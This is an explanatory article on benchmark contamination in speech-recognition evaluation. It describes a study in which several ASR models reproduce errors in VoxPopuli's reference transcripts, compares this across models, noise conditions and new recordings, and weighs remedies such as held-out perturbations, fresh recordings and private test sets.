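The reference transcripts for VoxPopuli, the set of European Parliament speeches on the Open ASR Leaderboard, contain many mistakes. For example, they often leave out a speaker's opening thanks to the president. A recogniser that transcribes these words correctly gets a higher WER than one that omits them.

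*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, a study from Hume AI, measured how often recognisers repeat mistakes in the reference transcripts. The researchers ran four recognisers on the test set and collected the 1,113 places where all four agreed on a correction to the reference. In a sample that people had corrected by hand, 93% of these corrections matched the human ones. A model's accept-reference rate is the share of the 1,113 places where it outputs the reference's mistaken wording.

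The table gives this rate for 11 models on the original recordings, on the same recordings with eight seconds of unrelated conversation added at the end, and on new European Parliament recordings from June 2026, which no model could have trained on.

| | Original | Conversation added | New recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cohere Transcribe** | 30% | 6% | 12% |
| **Canary-Qwen 2.5B** | 23% | 5% | 15% |
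| **Higgs Audio v3** | 21% | 3% | 17% |
| **Granite Speech 4.1 2B** | 21% | 20% | 12% |
| **Phi-4 Multimodal** | 19% | 5% | 19% |
| **Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2** | 18% | 6% | 12% |
| **Qwen3-ASR 0.6B** | 9% | 4% | 9% |
| **Moonshine Streaming** | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| **Voxtral Mini 3B** | 4% | 3% | 13% |
| **Kimi-Audio 7B** | 3% | 4% | 14% |
| **Whisper large-v3** | 2% | 2% | 7% |

The first six models also had the six lowest WERs on VoxPopuli. Four of the other five had helped to find the mistakes. This could have biased the comparison, although the researchers scored each of the four only on places the other three had flagged. The human corrections gave almost the same ranking, with rates of 52% for Cohere and 8% for Whisper.

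Cohere's model could recognise the words it left out. In a set of recordings that open with thanks to the president, it never transcribed the thanks when given the whole recording. Given only the opening words of the same recordings, it transcribed them 94% of the time. Something in the rest of the recording must have triggered the omission.

The mistakes affect roughly 3% of the reference words, so a model that repeats 30% of the mistakes instead of 2% gets a WER about 0.8 points lower on VoxPopuli. That would lower its average WER across the leaderboard's English sets by about a tenth of a point, as much as the gap between first and third place in March 2026.

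The study could not establish how models acquire this behaviour. About 40% of the speakers in the public test set also appear in the training set, but models did not repeat more mistakes for those speakers. Web-scale training doesn't seem to be the cause, since Whisper and Qwen3-ASR had low rates despite training on more speech than most of the first six models. VoxPopuli's own training recordings may make up a larger share of a smaller collection, and a model trained on that collection may therefore learn their conventions more thoroughly.

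In a second test, the researchers replaced a spoken number with silence. A model should only occasionally guess the number correctly from the rest of the sentence, but the best models on LibriSpeech did so about 40% of the time. On comparable sets of parliamentary recordings, Cohere's model recovered 18.5% of the silenced numbers from VoxPopuli and 7.4% from the new recordings. The difference was small for most other models, so this is weaker evidence than the repeated mistakes.

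### What noise does to these habits

Noise does not always stop models from recognising the benchmark, so a perturbation suite built from public recordings can still have this problem. The researchers tested this with white noise at 10 dB and with the echo of real rooms. Noise lowered the accept-reference rate of Canary-Qwen from 22% to 3%, of Higgs from 20% to 7% and of Parakeet from 17% to 4%. Cohere, Granite and Phi-4 kept repeating the mistakes in both noise and echo. Cohere's rate stayed at 29% with noise and fell to 26% with echo.

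This can distort a robustness score in two ways. Cohere's advantage from repeating mistakes carries over to the noisy version of the test, so its WER there is also too low. Canary-Qwen loses its advantage, so its WER rises by about 0.6 points (19% of the 3% of affected words) even if its transcripts now match the audio better. A benchmark that measures the rise in WER would count this as a lack of robustness. The 0.6 points hardly matter in strong noise, but they would matter in a test like Goswami's, where room echo added only about a point or less to the WER of Whisper models.

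These figures are for VoxPopuli. Speech Robust Bench starts from LibriSpeech and TED talks, and the study did not measure repeated mistakes on either. But it found that several models adapt their spelling to LibriSpeech, writing "Mister" there and "Mr" on VoxPopuli.

Another weakness of LibriSpeech is that its sentences come from books freely available online. Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, found 62% of its development and test sentences in the Pile, a public text collection that developers use to train language models. For Common Voice, the share was 32%. Many new recognisers use a language model as their decoder, and its training text may have included the correct transcripts.

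To measure the effect, Tseng and colleagues trained language models with and without the leaked books and built recognisers from them. The leaked text made a large model more likely to produce the leaked sentences, but it hardly changed the error rates. On LibriSpeech's clean test set, WER fell from 3.9% to 3.5% for leaked sentences and from 4.0% to 3.6% for the others, so the leak probably didn't cause the drop. They did not add noise, and leaked text could help more at 0 dB than in quiet, because a recogniser has to rely more on which words are likely when noise hides a word.

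### Comparing the remedies

Held-out perturbations are the easiest remedy because a program can apply them to existing recordings. Mintun and colleagues recommend using dissimilar sets of perturbations for development and for the final test. They consider ImageNet-C's four development corruptions too similar to its test corruptions. A speech benchmark could publish its ordinary noise and echo but keep a few unusual perturbations secret. This would help keep the secret perturbations out of training data, but that data could still include LibriSpeech's voices and sentences.

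New recordings address that second problem. For GigaSpeechBench, Tu and colleagues preferred recently published YouTube videos, and they collected the speech in its 14 languages and regional varieties from the previous year. However, two of the six Chinese dialects come from existing datasets. The protection is also temporary, because the recordings are public and later models can train on them.

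GigaSpeechBench's recordings are new, but they are also more spontaneous and noisier than the older sets of read sentences, so a low score on them doesn't prove that a model had overfitted to the older sets. Hume AI's researchers made a more informative comparison by collecting new speeches from the same parliament and new audiobooks from readers who had only recently started recording. Because the kind of speech stayed roughly constant, a difference between old and new scores is more likely to come from familiarity with the test.

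Private test sets stay useful longer, and Ayllon and colleagues, who also work for Hume AI, call them necessary. But users have to trust the people who hold the data. Appen and DataoceanAI supplied the private recordings for the Open ASR Leaderboard, and a speech researcher objected that both companies also sell training data to developers of recognisers. Hugging Face has asked them not to sell the test recordings and gives each supplier equal weight in the average. It accepts that a model trained on similar recordings from one of them could still have an advantage. Outsiders also can't check private transcripts for mistakes like the ones they found in VoxPopuli, whose data were public.

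Developers can easily disclose which test sets they removed from their training data, as well as the noise and room echo they added. OpenAI removed transcripts that overlapped with TED-LIUM, which it considered at higher risk of overlap, but it names no other test set.

Without such information, *PazaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, advises readers to use its scores to compare models, not to measure generalisation. Even these comparisons can be unfair if only some models have trained on the test data. The Open ASR Leaderboard's maintainers look for models that do unusually well on one dataset compared with the others. This check could expose a single model that had trained on a test set, but it is less likely to reveal a behaviour that the six best models on VoxPopuli share.

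Researchers could measure how much familiarity with LibriSpeech improves scores on Speech Robust Bench by applying the benchmark's perturbations to new audiobook recordings by new readers. If a recogniser's errors rose much more on the new recordings than on LibriSpeech at the same noise level, its published robustness score would be too good. If the increases were similar, familiarity with LibriSpeech probably would not explain the score, but familiarity with the noise still might.
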